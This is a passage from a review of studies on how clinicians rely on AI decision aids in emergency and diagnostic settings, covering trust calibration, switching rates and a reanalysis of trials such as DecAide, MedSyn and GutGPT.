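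To measure the two switching rates, researchers must record the clinician's first answer before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly, and 20 of them used this two-step method. These studies often report *s*₁ as "relative AI reliance" and 1 − *s*₂ as "relative self-reliance". Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people or online workers, so most of the direct evidence does not come from experts. The method may also change the behaviour it measures, because a person who has already committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view.

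### Does correctly placed trust improve diagnosis?

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested whether prompting physicians to think about an AI's reliability would make their diagnoses more accurate. Trust calibration means adjusting one's trust to match how reliable the AI is. Twenty physicians at a Japanese university hospital each read 20 medical histories, which real patients had entered on a tablet before seeing a doctor. Each history came with the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and the physicians had three minutes to name up to three. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis in half of them.

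The researchers randomly assigned ten of the physicians to also say, for every case, whether they believed the correct diagnosis was on the list. These physicians diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the ten who were not asked. With so few physicians, the result is compatible with anything from a benefit of about 4 percentage points to a harm of about 13.

Within the group that had the extra step, diagnostic accuracy was 54.5% when physicians had judged the list correctly (67 of 123 cases) and 20.8% when they had not (16 of 77). This large difference could mean that well-placed trust leads to better decisions, but there are other explanations.

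One is that the physicians had more help in the cases where they judged the list correctly. They believed most of the lists, including the wrong ones:

| | Diagnosis on the list | Diagnosis not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Physician believed it was on the list | 87 | 64 |
| Physician believed it was not | 13 | 36 |

The list therefore included the correct diagnosis in 87 of the 123 cases with correctly placed trust (71%), but in only 13 of the other 77 (17%). Physicians would probably have been more accurate in those 123 cases even if their judgements about the list had not affected their diagnoses.

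A correct diagnosis could also lead to well-placed trust, rather than result from it. A physician who recognises appendicitis from the history can look for it on the list and easily tell whether to trust the list. Some cases were also much easier than others. The odds of a correct diagnosis were about 22 times higher when the disease presented in a typical way, though this estimate is very imprecise because there were so few atypical cases.

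Sakamoto and colleagues adjusted for how typical the presentation was, how common the disease was, and the physician's sex and experience. Correctly placed trust was still associated with about six times the odds of a correct diagnosis. But their model did not include whether the AI's list contained the diagnosis, and adjustment cannot rule out that physicians recognised the disease before deciding whether to trust the list. A fairer comparison would use only cases in which the list contained the diagnosis and compare the accuracy of physicians who trusted it with that of physicians who didn't, though the order of events would still be uncertain.

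The randomised comparison avoids these problems, and it found no benefit. But it tested only the effect of asking physicians to judge the AI's list. They received no information about the AI's accuracy to help them, and they judged the list correctly in just 61.5% of cases, compared with the 50% they would have achieved by believing every list. Asking may also have raised their trust. At the end, the physicians who had been asked estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. An intervention that improved physicians' judgement of the list might still improve their diagnoses.

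### Trust and acceptance among nurses

The 68 participants in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, most of them nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations but rejected only 112 of the 680 correct ones (16.5%). Overall, they made the right choice in 66% of cases. Accepting every recommendation would have been right in 48% of cases, and rejecting every one in 52%.

These rates can't be used as *s*₁ and *s*₂ in the formula, because nobody diagnosed the cases without the AI. Some of the nurses who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have given up a correct one, but others may have made the same mistake on their own or had no diagnosis at all. Only the first group lost anything by accepting the advice. Nurses who rejected a wrong diagnosis did not necessarily know the right one. The experiment therefore measured over-reliance but can't show whether the AI would have helped or harmed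 these clinicians overall.

It does show that many people can still accept wrong advice when average trust falls. Each participant saw four correct recommendations, then a wrong one. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.4 out of 7 on the fourth case to 3.6 on the fifth, before participants learned that the advice was wrong, but 16 of the 34 people who saw that set still accepted the wrong recommendation. Participants chose whether to accept each recommendation before rating their trust on the same screen, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice. That would make the ratings match behaviour more closely than independent opinions would.

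After the researchers accounted for other factors, participants' trust in individual recommendations was clearly related to wanting to use AI in practice, but not to the general trust in AI they had reported before they started. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether participants who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its advice, so it is unclear how well trust predicts even acceptance in this group.

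Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to emergency care. The reference textbook dated from 2010, and nurses do not ordinarily make all of these diagnoses themselves. Participants came from an online panel that did not verify their professional licences. The researchers also fixed the order of right and wrong advice, so they could not fully separate the effect of an error from the effects of the case and its position in the series. One set had a 45-second limit for each case, and the researchers counted the 50 decisions that participants did not record in time as rejections. Excluding those decisions changes the results little, as participants then accepted 52% of the wrong advice and rejected 13% of the right advice. In a real emergency, though, running out of time is different from rejecting the advice, because the patient may need a treatment that nobody has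 ordered.

### The case for trusting a good tool

A clinician who ignores an AI never changes her decisions in response to it, so they don't improve however accurate the tool is. Some doctors in the trauma experiment ignored the AI's recommendations. Jackson and colleagues also cite two hospital deployments in which clinicians rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change.

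The dermatologists missed most of the benefit of the AI because they rejected too much of its advice. They were right in 64% of cases alone, and the AI was right in 79%. Accepting every recommendation would have improved their accuracy by 15 points, but they gained one. They resisted most of the wrong advice, which saved them from losing up to 11 points, but they also refused 90% of the corrections they needed. Some distrust made sense for the best of them, but the group as a whole would have done better with less. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, lay people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, little better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They could have improved a great deal by accepting more of its advice, even without getting better at judging it.

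Time pressure may make trust in AI more useful in emergencies. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that a time limit made clinicians less accurate without AI. With AI, they relied on it enough to perform as well as clinicians who had no limit. A rushed doctor makes more errors that an accurate tool could correct, but also has less time to notice when the tool is wrong, so the benefit depends on the AI staying accurate when the data are poor.

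Trust is therefore worth encouraging when the AI is more accurate than the clinicians who will use it, on the patients they will see. A hospital can find this out only by testing both the AI and the clinicians. How a hospital builds that trust also matters, because explanations, for example, can lead clinicians to accept more of the AI's wrong advice as well as more of its right advice. Telling doctors how the AI's accuracy compares with their own would at least give them a reason to trust it more on the kinds of cases they get wrong more often.

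Berger and colleagues propose an arrangement that depends much less on trust. A clinician and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second clinician who has not seen either answer decides. When the AI was right, the second clinician chose its answer in 71% of disagreements, about twice the rate at which people accepted correct advice given to them directly. The second clinician was worse at rejecting wrong answers (47%, against 80% for people given the advice), but because the AI was right far more often than wrong, the arrangement was about 4.5 points more accurate overall than giving people the advice. The researchers calculated this by combining answers that people had already given alone, and did not test the arrangement in a working team. It would also require a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A radiology department might manage that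 for routine scans, but a trauma team with two minutes to decide about a transfusion could do it only if a second qualified doctor was already in the room and had been following the case.

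## A trauma experiment that compared rankings with accuracy

Mastrianni and colleagues measured the accuracy of trauma clinicians' decisions with two kinds of AI screen and with no AI, then asked the clinicians to rank the three conditions. The clinicians ranked both screens above having no AI, but their accuracy measurably improved only with the screen that gave recommendations. Much of that improvement was in decisions they made before the recommendation appeared.

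### What the screens showed

The researchers first asked 19 physicians at Children's National Hospital in Washington, DC, which types of information they would consider when an AI advised them on a blood transfusion. Seventeen chose the recommended treatment, 15 chose the probability that the child would receive it, and 15 chose the patient data behind the advice. Only three chose details of how the developers had built the model, and only three chose information on how well it performed.

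Nine emergency physicians then commented on draft screens. Several preferred versions that highlighted both abnormal readings and changes over time. One found a label such as "medium risk" hard to interpret without a recommendation, but others worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation. Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?* identifies the resulting prototype as DecAide.

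The experiment compared three conditions: no AI, the running summary alone, and the summary plus recommendations. There was one recommendation for blood transfusion and one for brain surgery. They appeared with matching risk estimates after the case had been read aloud. Each participant judged three cases without AI, three with the summary and six with recommendations. The order of the conditions varied between groups of participants.

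The risk estimates and the recommendations always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. This matters because the risk estimates came from real statistical models, while the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves.

### How the researchers chose the cases and the AI's mistakes

The researchers chose difficult cases. They took five years of the hospital's trauma records and used two existing models to calculate each child's probability of receiving a transfusion or brain surgery. They kept 28 children for whom at least one probability fell in or near the middle of the range, dropped the four on which the reviewing physicians disagreed, and selected 12 of the rest. Six were borderline for transfusion and six for brain surgery. According to the answer key, three of the six children in each group needed the treatment.

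Participants had to decide on both treatments in each case, and a child who was borderline for one was often a clear case for the other. Fifteen of each participant's 24 decisions were borderline.

Thirty-five clinicians from six US hospital systems completed the experiment. Twenty worked in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. Sixteen of those in surgery were residents, doctors still training in their specialty. One critical care physician had trouble viewing two of the videos, so the researchers left out that person's decisions but kept the rankings. The accuracy analysis therefore covers 816 decisions (34 participants × 12 cases × 2 decisions per case). Participants also answered questions about three other emergency procedures, which made the task more realistic, but the AI gave no advice on these and the researchers did not analyse the answers.

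The simulated AI gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. Mastrianni and colleagues chose this 75% accuracy so that there would be enough errors to observe over-reliance, but not so many that participants would distrust the system. They put the errors only in borderline decisions, where a real model would be most likely to fail. Participants knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often.

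### Accuracy in the three conditions

Drexel University gives the percentages of correct decisions, and Mastrianni and colleagues give the statistical comparisons:

| Condition | Decisions | Correct | Odds ratio against no AI (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 204 | 55.8% | – | – |
| Summary | 204 | 56.3% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) | 0.33 |
| Summary and recommendations | 408 | 64.4% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) | 0.01 |

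The decision gain was therefore 0.5 percentage points with the summary and 8.6 points with recommendations.

An odds ratio compares the odds of being right in two conditions. Participants made about 126 correct decisions for every 100 wrong ones without AI, and about 181 with AI recommendations. Dividing 181 by 126 gives an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 would mean no difference. For a clinician with a 55.8% chance of making a correct decision, an odds ratio of 1.80 would raise that chance to about 69%, so it does not mean that clinicians were right 80% more often.

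The reported ratio is higher than 1.43 because the researchers adjusted for other influences on accuracy, including the clinician's specialty, the treatment and whether the decision was borderline. The adjustment had an even larger effect on the summary's result, raising the odds ratio from 1.02 to 1.26. The raw difference between the summary and no AI was only about one decision in 204. The cases that participants saw without AI were probably a little easier.

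Some adjustment was clearly necessary, because the odds of a correct answer were 5.76 times higher for decisions that were not borderline. Together with the overall accuracy, this suggests that participants were right about half the time on borderline decisions and about four-fifths of the time on the others. But the evidence for recommendations depends partly on the adjustment. A simple comparison of the raw counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, before correcting for three comparisons.

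When the researchers analysed only the borderline decisions, the odds ratio comparing AI recommendations with no AI rose to 2.23 (1.29 to 3.87). This fits the idea that advice helps most when clinicians are unsure. The gain would therefore probably be smaller among ordinary trauma patients, many of whom clearly do or don't need treatment.

### The rankings beside the accuracy results

After the last case, all 35 participants ranked the three conditions by how effectively they supported decisions, by efficiency and by overall preference.

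| | Summary against no AI | Recommendations against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked as more effective | Yes (p = 0.05) | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Preferred overall | No significant difference | Yes (p = 0.049) |
| Measured accuracy | No significant difference (p = 0.33) | Higher (p = 0.01) |

The rankings match the accuracy results for the recommendations but only partly for the summary, which clinicians ranked as more effective than no AI even though they did not make measurably better decisions with it. A hospital that relied only on the effectiveness rankings would have had as much reason to believe in the summary as in the recommendations.

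The summary may still have improved accuracy. For a decision with a 55.8% chance of being correct without AI, the interval for the summary runs from about 50% to 71%, so the summary could have made decisions somewhat worse or much better. That range includes the estimate for recommendations, which is about 69% for the same decision (odds ratio 1.80). In a direct comparison of the two screens, recommendations had an odds ratio of 1.44 against the summary (0.96 to 2.14, p = 0.15), so it is unclear whether adding recommendations improved accuracy.

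The clinicians did not reliably rank one screen above the other either. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people preferred one kind of explanation but caught more errors with the other. The trauma experiment showed no such reversal. The clinicians may have been right that both screens helped, and the experiment may have been too small to confirm that the summary did.

Participants may also have valued the summary for reasons other than accuracy. Several said that spoken findings were hard to keep track of and that they used the screen to review them, spot abnormal readings or check their own logic. These uses help a busy team leader, but participants took about the same share of the available time in all three conditions. The efficiency rankings differed overall (p = 0.04), although no two conditions differed significantly. Clinicians who found the task less tiring with the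 screen could reasonably call it more efficient even if they took just as long.

Participants also probably had little basis for ranking the conditions by accuracy, because the procedure did not include telling them which of their decisions were correct. One emergency physician reported changing some decisions after seeing a recommendation without always being sure the changes were right. A question about effectiveness would then mostly measure how well supported participants felt.

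### What happened when a recommendation appeared

The AI needed the examination findings first, so its recommendations came late by design, and most clinicians didn't wait for the recommendations. In about half of all decisions, participants chose a first answer after hearing the paramedics' report and the hospital's first vital signs, before any examination findings. In 44 of 408 cases, they had answered the transfusion question by the time the voice had described how the injury happened. Across the whole experiment, they later changed only 11% of their answers.

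Participants could move to the next case as soon as they had answered, and many did so before the recommendation appeared:

| What the participant did | Recommendation correct | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the case before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Kept an earlier right answer | 88 | 29 |
| Kept an earlier wrong answer | 51 | 26 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 15 | 1 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 3 (or 15) | 2 |
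| Gave a first answer afterwards, right | 29 | 6 |
| Gave a first answer afterwards, wrong | 15 (or 3) | 6 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

Two entries are uncertain because of an apparent error in the paper. Mastrianni and colleagues report 69 wrong answers after a correct recommendation had appeared. They list 51 that participants had chosen earlier and 15 described as changes to a wrong answer, which add up to only 66. Their other breakdowns also include first answers given after the recommendation, so they probably left that category out here by mistake. If so, the missing three could be either first answers or changes of mind.

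If 15 people changed from right to wrong after correct advice, they cancelled out the 15 who changed from wrong to right. More likely, three people changed to a wrong answer and 15 gave a wrong first answer. So many clinicians are unlikely to have abandoned a right answer just after the AI agreed with it, when only two did so after the AI contradicted them.

Neither reading affects the 97 cases in which the recommendation conflicted with an answer the participant had already chosen. In 66 of these, the participant's answer was wrong and the advice was correct, and participants switched in 15 (23%). In the other 31, the participant's answer was right and the advice was wrong, and participants switched in 2 (6%). These two switching rates determine decision gain. They suggest that the trauma clinicians judged advice better than the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues, who switched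 slightly more often to wrong advice than to right advice. But two switches out of 31 are too few to give a reliable rate, and the trauma clinicians still kept a wrong answer in 51 cases when the right one was on the screen.

The table also shows that acceptance can greatly overstate an AI's influence. Participants saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and ended with the answer it advised in 34 of them, so counting agreement alone would put over-reliance at 48%. But in 26 of those 34, the participant had chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. The wrong advice could have changed at most eight of these answers, although it may also have discouraged some participants from reconsidering answers that were already wrong.

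### What produced the gain?

If the recommendations caused the improvement, participants should have been more accurate when the advice was correct than when it was wrong. The researchers found no detectable difference (p = 0.47). This is weak evidence that the advice had no effect, because the test included all 408 decisions in the recommendation condition, including 134 that participants finished before seeing any advice. When the advice appeared in time, participants were right in 65% of decisions where it was correct (132 of 203) and 51% where it was wrong (36 of 71). That gap probably exaggerates the effect of the advice, since all the wrong recommendations concerned borderline decisions, which were harder anyway.

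The timing of the answers is more puzzling:

| When participants chose their final answer | No AI | Summary | Summary and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the voice was still presenting the case | 56% correct | 55% correct | 64% correct |
| After the voice had stopped | 55% correct | 65% correct | 68% correct |

While the voice was speaking, the summary and recommendation conditions looked identical, yet final answers from this period were nine points more accurate in the recommendation condition. After the voice stopped, only the recommendation group had recommendations to look at, and the difference was three points.

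A small part of the nine-point gap comes from how the table sorts answers. When a participant corrected a mistake after seeing the recommendation, the final answer moved from the top row to the bottom one, leaving fewer wrong answers in the top row. Based on the overall accuracy and the counts of changed answers, participants in the recommendation condition were right in about 62% or 63% of the decisions they made before the recommendation appeared, which is still well above 55%.

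A rough calculation suggests that the advice could directly explain less than half of the gain. Participants made about 35 more correct decisions with recommendations than they would have made at the no-AI rate. On the more likely reading of the uncertain figures, changes of mind after the recommendation added a net 11 correct decisions. First answers given after the recommendation added about four more, assuming those participants would otherwise have been right 56% of the time. Together, these account for about 15 of the 35, or about nine on the other reading.

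Mastrianni and colleagues argue that recommendations often worked as a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people stop and think before they settle on an answer. They suggest that the summary alone did not challenge first impressions in the same way. One emergency physician said that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when wrong because it "forces me to stop and think". This explanation fits the 15 corrected answers, but can't account for better answers from people who had not yet seen a recommendation.

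Something else must have produced the rest of the difference. Easier cases are an unlikely explanation, because adjusting for difficulty made the estimated benefit larger. Participants may have listened more critically once they knew the screen would show a recommendation, but the experiment could not test this. Chance could also account for much of the difference, since the two screens did not differ significantly in accuracy. Repeating the experiment could separate these possibilities if participants were promised a recommendation in every case but shown one in only half of them.

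Even if the advice had little direct effect here, it might have more in a real resuscitation, where a doctor can't skip to the next patient after 40 seconds. Showing it earlier could give it more influence, but Mastrianni and colleagues point out that an earlier recommendation would use less information and might be wrong more often. For a child who is bleeding heavily, a less accurate early recommendation could still be better than an accurate one that arrives after the team has decided.

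### Why clinicians disagreed about the recommendations

Eighteen of the 35 participants said they had considered the AI's recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. Those who considered them often said they used them to check a decision they had already made. One senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" when a recommendation conflicted with the surgeon's own judgment, because it led to second-guessing.

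Several of those who ignored the recommendations thought the advice lacked nuance, since many factors can influence a decision in an emergency. Others distrusted the system because it could be wrong and nobody had told them how it had learned to give advice. The same senior surgeon said that knowing how colleagues had trained was a reason to trust them, and that there was no equivalent reason to trust the AI.

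Almost none of the physicians in the first survey had asked for this information. The two groups differed, since the survey reached mostly emergency physicians at one hospital and the experiment mostly surgeons across six hospital systems. Even so, clinicians may not know what they need in order to trust a tool until its advice conflicts with their own judgment about a patient. If a hospital asks staff what a screen should show before they have used the tool, it could easily leave out something that matters later.

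Participants also worried that overruling the AI could damage trust within the team or count against them in court. One surgical resident felt more like a student of the AI than its supervisor, and expected to be more afraid of contradicting it in real time. Another thought that doctors would manage, because they already overrule test results that don't fit the patient. In the experiment, participants worked alone and anonymously, so they could ignore the advice without these risks. The low rate of switching to wrong advice might not hold for a junior doctor whose whole team can see the screen.

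The summary worried clinicians much less. One resident expected it to be "pretty objective". But a summary can mislead by leaving things out, and DecAide showed only findings the team had already reported. The researchers suggest also displaying what is missing, such as a blood pressure that nobody has taken yet. They introduced errors only into the recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show whether clinicians would notice a faulty summary. If clinicians check the summary less carefully because they consider it objective, they could be more vulnerable to its mistakes than to a bad recommendation.

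### Rankings by a group and gains by individuals

The rankings and accuracy results are for the group as a whole, so they don't show whether the clinicians who trusted the recommendations most also improved most. The average gain of 8.6 points could have come entirely from the 18 people who considered the recommendations, or entirely from the others.

Mastrianni and colleagues collected some of the data needed to test whether participants' opinions of the AI predicted their accuracy. They asked each participant to estimate the accuracy of the recommendations from 0% to 100%, though they did not use a trust questionnaire. They list this question in an appendix but do not report the answers or compare any participant's opinions with that participant's own accuracy. Even the average estimate would be interesting, because the recommendations were 75% accurate and participants had to guess that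 figure without seeing an answer key.

They could also have compared the 18 participants who considered the recommendations with the 12 who ignored them. If the advice itself caused the gain, the 12 should have done no better with recommendations than with the summary alone. If the 12 improved as much as the 18, that would suggest something other than the advice was responsible.

Either analysis would have been very imprecise. Each participant made only six decisions without AI, so one lucky guess would change that person's starting accuracy by 17 percentage points. A reliable test would need far more decisions from each clinician. The researchers also detected no differences in accuracy between individuals after accounting for factors such as specialty. The 34 clinicians may still have differed in skill, but 24 decisions each were too few to tell them apart. Measuring how much each clinician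 gained from the AI is even harder because it requires comparing two noisy scores for the same person.

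## Language models and other AI aids in simulated emergency cases

Five other research teams have tested AI aids in simulated emergencies. Four of the aids used language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. None of the teams reported whether the people who rated the AI highest also improved most with it, and most collected only part of the data needed to find out. But their results show several ways an AI's effect on decisions can differ from its effect on confidence, trust or willingness to use it again.

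### Better decisions, but no ratings of the AI

In a system called MedSyn, a physician starts with only the patient's chief complaint, such as chest pain, and questions a language model that has the full clinical record. Sayin, Schlicht and colleagues (2025, *MedSyn*) built an early version in which a second language model played the physician. The simulated physician asked for an initial evaluation, the assistant summarised the main symptoms and suggested a diagnosis, and they discussed the case until the simulated physician was ready to write a final diagnosis. Sayin, Vo Hong and colleagues (2026, *Human-LLM Dialogue Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Emergency Care*) then tested MedSyn with seven real physicians, three seniors and four residents, who worked on 52 cases from a database of hospital records in sessions with and without the AI.

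Graders who did not know which answers came from the AI sessions scored residents' correctness on hard cases at 0.589 without the model and 0.734 with it. The overall result is less certain. The share of completely correct answers rose by 9.2 percentage points after the researchers standardised for difficulty, which means they calculated the rate at each level of difficulty and combined the rates in fixed proportions, so that having more easy cases could not make a session look better. The gain was about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.47), but its p-value was 0.071, and with only seven physicians, one or two unusual people could have produced it or hidden a larger one.

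The automated scores improved more convincingly. Any-match accuracy, which presumably counts an answer as correct if any of the physician's diagnoses matches one in the record, rose by 0.156 (p < 0.0001). Residents also had the largest gain in F1 (0.138, p < 0.0001), a score that combines precision, the share of a physician's diagnoses that are in the record, with recall, the share of the record's diagnoses that the physician named:

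F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This score can rise without an improvement in the main diagnosis. Suppose a record lists pneumonia, chronic lung disease, high blood pressure, diabetes and high cholesterol, and a physician names the first two. Her precision is 1 and her recall is 0.4, so her F1 is 0.57. If the model mentions diabetes and high blood pressure and she adds them, her F1 rises to 0.89, although she hasn't changed her mind about why the patient came in. The early MedSyn paper describes this problem in the same database, where physicians record codes for every condition a patient has, including ones unrelated to the chief complaint. The average record in its test set had between five and six codes. Some of the automated gain in the 2026 study may therefore come from a fuller list of background conditions, which would explain why the graders' results were less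 clear.

Some of the improvement may also have come from the information the model supplied rather than from its advice. In the early version, the unaided physician had only the chief complaint. If the seven real physicians also started with only that, the model gave them the patient's history and test results as well as its opinion, and letting them read the record might have helped as much. Emergency physicians can usually read at least part of a patient's record, so a better comparison would give the unaided group the record and a few minutes to read it.

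Seniors asked the model targeted questions to test a particular hypothesis, while residents asked broader ones. A senior who suspects a blood clot in the lung might ask only for the oxygen level and any recent surgery. A resident might ask what stands out in the case and receive the model's interpretation along with the facts. If both rated the model's usefulness, the senior would mostly be rating it as a quick way to look things up, while the resident would mostly be rating its judgement. Seniors and residents also agreed more when they used the AI (an increase of 0.145). Residents may have come closer to the seniors' standard, but people who consult the same model can also pick up the same mistakes.

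The abstract of the 2026 study provides evidence that the AI improved physicians' decisions. It mentions no ratings of the model's usefulness, trustworthiness or robustness, so it doesn't show whether the physicians' opinions of the model would have predicted who improved.

The residents in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Stroke Neuroimaging* (2026) improved slightly with an AI that was less accurate than they were. Forty-eight emergency medicine residents each judged 35 brain imaging cases, 16 with strokes and 19 normal. They gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then did both again after seeing the AI's output. They were right 72.7% of the time on their own, compared with 62.9% for the AI. The AI detected 13 of the 16 strokes but wrongly flagged 10 of the 19 normal cases as strokes.

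After seeing the AI's output, the residents corrected 86 wrong answers and changed 54 right ones to wrong, a net improvement of 32 decisions out of 1,680 (1.9 percentage points). The researchers counted 179 changes in total. The other 39 are hard to explain, because with only two possible diagnoses, every switch either corrects a wrong answer or makes a right one wrong. The reported p-value for the net improvement is 0.004, which fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.009.

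The researchers also counted how often residents kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, which makes it possible to work out both switching rates:

| First answer and AI output | Cases | Resident switched | Resident did not switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident wrong, AI right | 203 | 86 (42%) | 117 |
| Resident right, AI wrong | 369 | 54 (15%) | 315 |

Accepting every AI answer would have lowered the residents' accuracy by about 10 points. Their accuracy rose because they were nearly three times as likely to accept a useful correction as a harmful one. Their *d*′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was about 0.9, roughly twice the average that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. The pattern of the AI's mistakes may have made wrong advice easier to spot. When it reported a stroke, it was right in 13 of 23 cases, and when it reported a normal scan,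 it was right in 9 of 12. A resident who suspected that it gave too many false positives could discount its positive results and trust its negative ones more.

More trust would probably not have helped these residents. If they had accepted 60% of the useful corrections with the same ability to judge advice, they would also have accepted about 27% of the harmful ones, and their gain would have fallen from 1.9 to 1.3 points. A trust questionnaire would have been especially informative because a high score might have predicted a smaller gain, but the only rating in the study's abstract is the residents' confidence in their own diagnoses.

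### Confidence and accuracy

Confidence in a diagnosis differs from trust in the tool that helped with it, but researchers sometimes report both opinions as benefits of AI. The stroke residents' confidence rose by an average of 0.165 points after they saw the AI's output (p < 0.001). A small rise is reasonable, since their final answers were slightly better and a matching answer from a second source is some evidence that the first is right. But the counts above imply that the resident and the AI were both wrong in about 15% of cases, where matching answers would have reinforced the resident's mistake.

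Residents were also more likely to change answers they had been less confident in. Low confidence therefore helps predict when an AI will influence a decision, but not necessarily whether the decision improves. The residents' length of training made no significant difference to accuracy.

In a Finnish trauma course, teams without AI were more confident and more accurate than teams with it. Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, studied 41 final-year students in eight existing teams. They gave four teams, chosen at random, a laptop with ChatGPT-4o mini, a small free model that is now far behind the best ones. All eight teams worked through 18 scenarios. Each scenario began with a short video, and the students then treated a mannequin or simpler model while answering questions about diagnosis and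 treatment. The teams with the chatbot had no instructions on how to use it, and all of them wrote to it in Finnish.

Students in both groups became more confident in managing trauma, but those without the chatbot gained more (p = 0.02). The researchers did not adjust the confidence scores for teammates sharing a session, so this difference is less certain than the p-value suggests. The teams without the chatbot were right in 67 of 72 scenarios (93%) and the teams with it in 60 of 72 (83%), a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Average response times did not differ significantly.

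All the difference in accuracy came from four scenarios:

| Task | Correct without chatbot | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| List what each compartment of the lower leg contains | 2 of 4 teams | 4 of 4 teams |
| Describe how surgeons fix a shin bone with a nail | 3 of 4 teams | 0 of 4 teams |
| Identify and rank the complications of that operation | 2 of 4 teams | 0 of 4 teams |
| Say when to open the chest after inserting a chest drain | 4 of 4 teams | 0 of 4 teams |

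All four teams with the chatbot answered the same three questions wrong and the other 15 right. The chatbot may have given each team the same wrong answers, but this can't be checked because nobody kept a systematic record of the conversations. Facilitators noticed several factual errors in its Finnish replies and saw teams defer to it without enough discussion. The first three tasks in the table test textbook knowledge more than decision-making. Only the question about opening the chest resembles a choice that a trauma team would have to make quickly.

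The chatbot may also have harmed the students' discussions. Facilitators rated the teamwork of all four teams without it at 5 out of 5, and the teams with it at 3, 3, 4 and 5 (p = 0.08). They saw students in the chatbot teams turn to the laptop or read the chatbot's replies in silence, while the other teams talked through the case. But the facilitators' expectations may have influenced the scores, because they knew which teams had the chatbot and used an unvalidated rating scale.

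The 22 students with the chatbot also filled in a questionnaire afterwards, giving each statement a score from 1 to 5. Their answers differed considerably from item to item:

| Statement about the chatbot | Median |
|---|---|
| It provided valuable insights for decision-making | 3 |
| It improved my ability to manage trauma cases | 3 |
| It was sometimes more harmful than helpful | 3 |
| It increased my confidence in handling real cases | 2 |
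| I encountered inaccuracies or limitations | 4 |
| I am willing to use it in future training | 4 |

The students' neutral usefulness ratings fit the accuracy results fairly well, since the chatbot did not help overall. The students may have judged it realistically because facilitators gave them feedback after each case, showing which answers were wrong. The clinicians in the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues ranked the screens without such feedback. But the students rated their willingness to use the chatbot again higher than its usefulness, so a hospital that asked only about future use would have got a more favourable result than one that asked about decisions.

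The researchers did not compare these ratings with accuracy. The comparison would have shown nothing, because all four teams that used the chatbot got 15 of 18 scenarios right. Even if the scores had varied, they would have been hard to link to individual ratings, because four to six people made each team's decisions and may have had different opinions of the chatbot.

### Trust, ease of use and intention to use

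Researchers at Yale measured trust directly, but in their early results they scored participants' knowledge rather than their decisions. They built GutGPT, a chatbot to help clinicians care for patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract. It answers questions using clinical guidelines and reports predictions from a separate risk model, which estimates whether a patient will need hospital treatment, such as a transfusion, or die within 30 days. *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT* (Chan, You and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with physicians and medical students in teams of two to four, who examined a mannequin and used a practice version of an electronic medical record.

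In the first part of the experiment, each team handled three patients and chose whether to discharge them, keep them for observation or admit them. All the teams had a dashboard that showed the risk model's predictions, and some, chosen at random, also had GutGPT. Participants answered a survey before and after. In the preliminary results, from 55 people, trust rose in both groups. Perceived ease of use rose particularly among participants with GutGPT, but intention to use AI rose most among those with only the dashboard. People can therefore find a tool easier to use without becoming keener to use it, although the sample was small and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

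The rise in trust might have had little to do with either tool. The survey asked about AI clinical decision support systems (AI-CDSS) in general, with statements such as "I believe AI-CDSS is reliable". Participants also took a training module on these systems between the first survey and the simulation, which alone could have raised trust in both groups.

Chan and colleagues do not report how many of the teams' discharge and admission decisions were right. They could have scored these decisions, because US guidelines recommend identifying very-low-risk patients who can go home. Instead, they gave participants a quiz on managing this kind of bleeding before and after a second set of scenarios. They randomised the teams again for these scenarios, to use either GutGPT with the dashboard or the dashboard with ordinary internet searches. Quiz scores generally improved in both groups. Knowing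 the guidelines should help doctors make better decisions, but a quiz doesn't measure whether they would send the right patients home.

*Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support* (Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues, 2024) examines more closely how people used GutGPT. The researchers interviewed 31 participants from 12 teams, analysed what they typed and asked them to rate four statements about usability. They conclude that adding the chatbot made the system easier to use and that answers with citations increased trust. But the usability statements were all positive, such as "I felt confident using the system", so anyone inclined to agree with survey statements would have given the system a good score. Only 22 of the 31 participants rated the statements, because the researchers added them partway through the study.

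In the interviews, participants described GutGPT as a team member that could confirm their first impression or help with a borderline decision. One user typed that a patient's test results were normal, proposed discharge and asked whether GutGPT agreed. If clinicians use a chatbot mainly to confirm their decisions, their trust could grow without their decisions improving.

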